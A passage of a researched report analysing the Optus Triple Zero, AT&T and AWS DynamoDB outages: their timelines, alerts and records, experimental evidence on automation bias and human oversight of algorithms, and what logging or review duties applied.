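- An Optus engineer chose to isolate the equipment "to err on the side of caution", although the six previous upgrades of this type had not required it.
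- The request to Nokia did not clearly say that traffic had to be diverted.
- Nokia chose a procedure from 2022 that left out the diversion, although a newer one existed.
- Three people reviewed the procedure and missed the omission.
- Nokia classified the work as both urgent and "no impact", so it bypassed a deeper engineering review.

Optus stressed in its submission to a parliamentary inquiry that the three reviewers worked for Nokia, according to iTnews' *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia*. The review found mistakes at both companies.

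When the gateway stopped working, each phone controlled whether it tried another gateway, another company's network or another radio technology. Optus had earlier cut the time allowed for one attempt from 600 seconds to 10, because one model of phone had trouble reconnecting after a failed emergency call. The shorter limit appears to have made it harder for phones to switch networks during the outage, and may have blocked some emergency calls.

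Of 605 attempted emergency calls, 84 got through by another route within Optus, 66 got through on a rival network, and 455 failed. Some reports, including the Geraldton Guardian's *Optus triple-0 failure*, say about 600 calls were blocked, but that is roughly the number attempted. Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026) reports more than 450 failures and says the outage has been linked to two deaths.

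An alert went off within minutes, but Nokia's engineers dismissed it as a side effect of the upgrade work. After a second alert about half an hour later, Optus opened an incident and asked Nokia whether the upgrade was responsible, but nobody investigated. Checks after the work showed more calls failing, but the engineers missed this.

Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a failure in a few states. Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls, could not see the problem either. Only 66 extra calls reached other networks over 14 hours in three states and territories, too few to stand out, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*.

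Five customers phoned Optus between 10.13 a.m. and 2.11 p.m. to report that they could not reach Triple Zero. The staff followed a script that asked about immediate danger and did not pass on any of the reports. Optus tested emergency calls only after South Australia's ambulance service contacted it at 1.31 p.m. At 2.20 p.m. it told Nokia to unlock the gateway, and service returned within minutes.

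Optus's early statements show that a quick look at the records can mislead. iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage* reports that the company's chief executive said no alarms had indicated failing emergency calls. That may be literally true if the two alerts did not mention emergency calls. According to emails released by the Department of Infrastructure (2025), Optus told the government at 2.52 p.m. on the day of the outage that 10 calls might have been affected, but the eventual figure was about 45 times higher.

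Schott blamed a lack of care and of "disciplined adherence to procedure". Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on a software engineer's blog, objects that the engineers correctly carried out a procedure that three colleagues had approved. It criticises the review for not examining why the old procedure looked right to them, or whether the monitoring screens made the rising failures hard to see.

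The objection is convincing about the reviewers, since telling people to be more careful will not help if the next omission is equally hard to spot. It is less convincing about the outage as a whole, because some engineers missed planning meetings and others did not escalate their doubts, which are failures of discipline as well as design.

In July 2026 Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, took Optus to court, alleging 1,005 breaches of its duties to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to it (ACMA, 2026). The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per breach, or about A$251 million in total. Optus said it was reviewing the allegations, according to The Business Times' *Australian regulator commences court proceedings against Singtel’s Optus* (2026).

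A Department of Infrastructure briefing records that the regulator had planned to examine the systems that alert Optus to faults. However, the court case, as ACMA describes it, concerns customers' calls to Triple Zero that did not get through. It does not allege that Optus broke a duty to log, monitor or oversee anything, which would be harder to prove.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

In the third case, automation itself caused the failure. DynamoDB is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) database that many other AWS services depend on. Other computers find it through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a plan listing which servers should receive traffic. Three others, called Enactors, independently apply the plans.

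AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how these programs deleted the database's address for its Northern Virginia region at 11.48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, and then met unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied the latest.
3. The delayed Enactor, relying on its earlier check, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
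4. The second Enactor deleted the old plan as out of date, which removed every address for the database in that region.

Each program followed its rules, but the delayed Enactor acted on a check that had been correct when made and was no longer valid, much like the tool in the earlier example that changed an antenna after losing its permission. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so people had to repair it.

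Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes, but they had to repair some of their own tools, which the outage had disabled, before they could restore the addresses at 2.25 a.m. By then other systems had backlogs. The software that manages AWS's rented servers had so much work waiting that tasks expired before it could finish them. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before they limited new work and restarted selected machines.

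Later that morning, automatic health checks began taking working equipment out of service. At 9.36 a.m. engineers solved the problem by switching off that one function and leaving the rest running. An override that could only stop the whole service would have made matters worse.

AWS does not say how many customers the outage affected. Companies that used its call-centre service could not handle calls normally, and their callers heard busy tones, error messages or silence. For almost three hours, customers could not open a support case.

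AWS mentions no breach of a legal duty. The FCC's outage-reporting rules apply to communications providers, not to a cloud database. Under the EU regulation for cloud companies, similar software would normally have to log changes to critical configuration. Such a log could show two authorised programs making authorised changes without revealing that one had relied on an outdated check.

AWS evidently had better records than that, because it could reconstruct the order of events in detail. But the reconstruction is the company's own account, and outsiders cannot check it against the logs. AWS has voluntarily promised to publish a summary after major failures and keep it available for at least five years, but the promise does not cover the underlying logs.

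### Where the hours went

The outages lasted about equally long, but for different reasons.

| Outage | Time until people corrected the original fault | Time from then to general recovery | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | About 2 hours | About 10 hours | Phones registering again all at once |
| Optus | About 14 hours | Minutes | Nobody recognised the failure |
| AWS | 2 hours 37 minutes | About 12 hours | Backlogs in systems that depended on the database |

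People could override the system in all three cases. At Optus, a stop button would not have helped, because nobody knew anything was wrong. At AT&T and AWS, engineers reversed the fault fairly quickly and then spent most of the day dealing with its consequences. Testing the recovery under realistic load would have helped them more than another override control.

The Optus records let a reviewer reconstruct the night almost minute by minute. They did not help the callers, because the people who saw the alerts had a plausible, harmless explanation for them. Keeping the logs longer would not have changed that, but an alarm for each state might have helped, since a sharp fall in completed emergency calls in South Australia is harder to attribute to routine maintenance.

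Investigations like these cannot show how often human checks succeed, because nobody writes an official report when a reviewer spots a missing step and the network keeps working. Experiments can measure the success rate because the researchers know how many errors they planted.

### Do people catch a machine's errors?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) started much of the current debate. It examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that they rest on weak evidence. Most of the policies assume that a person can recognise when the algorithm is wrong, but the research Green reviewed suggested that people often accept bad advice and reject good advice.

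Green also argues that ineffective oversight does harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would be able to review that justification before the agency goes ahead.

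Two experiments from 2025 support the first argument. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a large language model. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases.

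The doctors given sound advice scored 85% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The sample was small and the cases were on paper, so the exact figure may not apply elsewhere. But the doctors were qualified and working in their own field, and their training should have made them cautious.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop*, in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. The researchers required some participants to correct any suggestion they marked as wrong, and these participants were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who viewed it favourably.

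The first result matters for control room design because an engineer who can accept a network change with one click, but must write a justification to reject it, has an incentive to accept. An operator could reduce this incentive by making both choices equally easy and asking for the reasons later.

Neither experiment took place in a control room. Doctors who read a case have all the information in front of them, whereas a network engineer may watch several screens for hours without seeing a fault, which could make errors harder to catch. But the engineer often has independent evidence that the participants lacked, such as customer complaints or readings from another sensor.

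### What training, time and authority can do

Defenders of human oversight reply that people perform badly when organisations prepare them badly. An older experiment, in a setting closer to a control room, offers some support. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated assistant that diagnosed faults. Some of them saw the assistant make mistakes during training.

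Those participants later checked more of the assistant's advice before following it, but still not everything they should have. The researchers concluded that the training might not be enough to eliminate the risk. Together with the Pakistani result, this suggests that the content of training matters more than its length. A drill in which the software fails is probably better preparation than a lecture on the limits of AI, even though the lecture is easy to document.

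The most relevant evidence on time comes from *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. Their experiment, with 199 participants, tested interfaces that interrupt quick agreement with an AI. Some participants had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and others had to request it. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did.

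Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. An operator that chooses software based on its engineers' preferences could therefore end up with the less safe version. Forced pauses are practical only for selected decisions, because reviewing every decision of the energy-saving loop described earlier would take 1,000 shifts a day.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied real decisions at a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where software scored the risk in each reported case. A technical fault had caused the software to show some incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

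These workers could check the number against other information about the families, which they had experience in judging. The Optus reviewers also had the authority to object and presumably more than a few seconds to read the procedure, but all three missed the same omission. Authority and time seem to help mainly when the overseer has an independent way to recognise the error.

The evidence therefore supports Green's criticism of oversight that consists of a name on a form, but not the stronger claim that people cannot oversee automated systems. There is too little evidence to estimate how many errors a trained telecom engineer would catch. A company could find out by planting realistic faults in a test network and measuring how many its staff notice and how quickly.

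### Little evidence on operators' readiness

No one appears to have published an independent survey or audit of how well telecom operators document and oversee AI decisions. The industry surveys discussed earlier come from TM Forum, its partner Bain, and NVIDIA, which sells AI chips. They mainly measure how much work operators have automated, so a high score does not show that anyone could explain an automated decision a year later.

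The Schott review, which Optus commissioned, provides the most specific evidence about a single operator. According to TelSoc, internal audits had already identified many of the problems behind the outage, but the auditors lacked the standing to make managers act on them. The review also found that Optus had historically given its risk department too few resources and too little authority.

This evidence concerns one company's general network management, not its use of AI, so it cannot stand for the whole industry. It does suggest that a survey should pick one automated change from eight months ago and ask the company to produce the inputs, the software version and the reason for the change within a day. Asking whether the company has an audit process and a rule requiring peer review would be less informative, because almost any large operator can truthfully say yes.

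### No duty, a duty on paper, or a breach

No logging or oversight duty seems to have applied to most of the failures at AT&T and AWS. AT&T's employees skipped a review that the company required, but the FCC did not describe that review as a legal obligation. AWS had no tested procedure for clearing its backlog, and nothing in its account suggests that a law required one. Because neither outage is known to have involved AI, a law like the EU AI Act would not have imposed such a duty, even if it had been in force and covered both networks.

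The Optus case shows how a company can meet a duty only on paper. Three people approved the procedure, the systems raised alerts, and staff opened an incident, so an inspector checking only whether these steps had happened could have passed all three. These were internal controls, but a company could satisfy a statutory duty of human review in the same way if the law required only that a review take place.

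Clear breaches are easier to find where the law requires a specific result. According to ACMA, companies in the Optus group paid more than A$12 million in penalties over emergency calls after an earlier outage in November 2023. The 2025 case is still before the court. The FCC's referral of AT&T also concerned 911 calls and outage reports rather than oversight.

Authorities have enforced some duties to keep records and give explanations, but in settings other than the three outages, such as CK's dispute over her refused phone contract and NERC's 2019 settlement over its security standards. Neither case depended on whether a person could have overridden a machine. People could override the machines in all three outages, and at Optus it took them minutes once they knew they had to.
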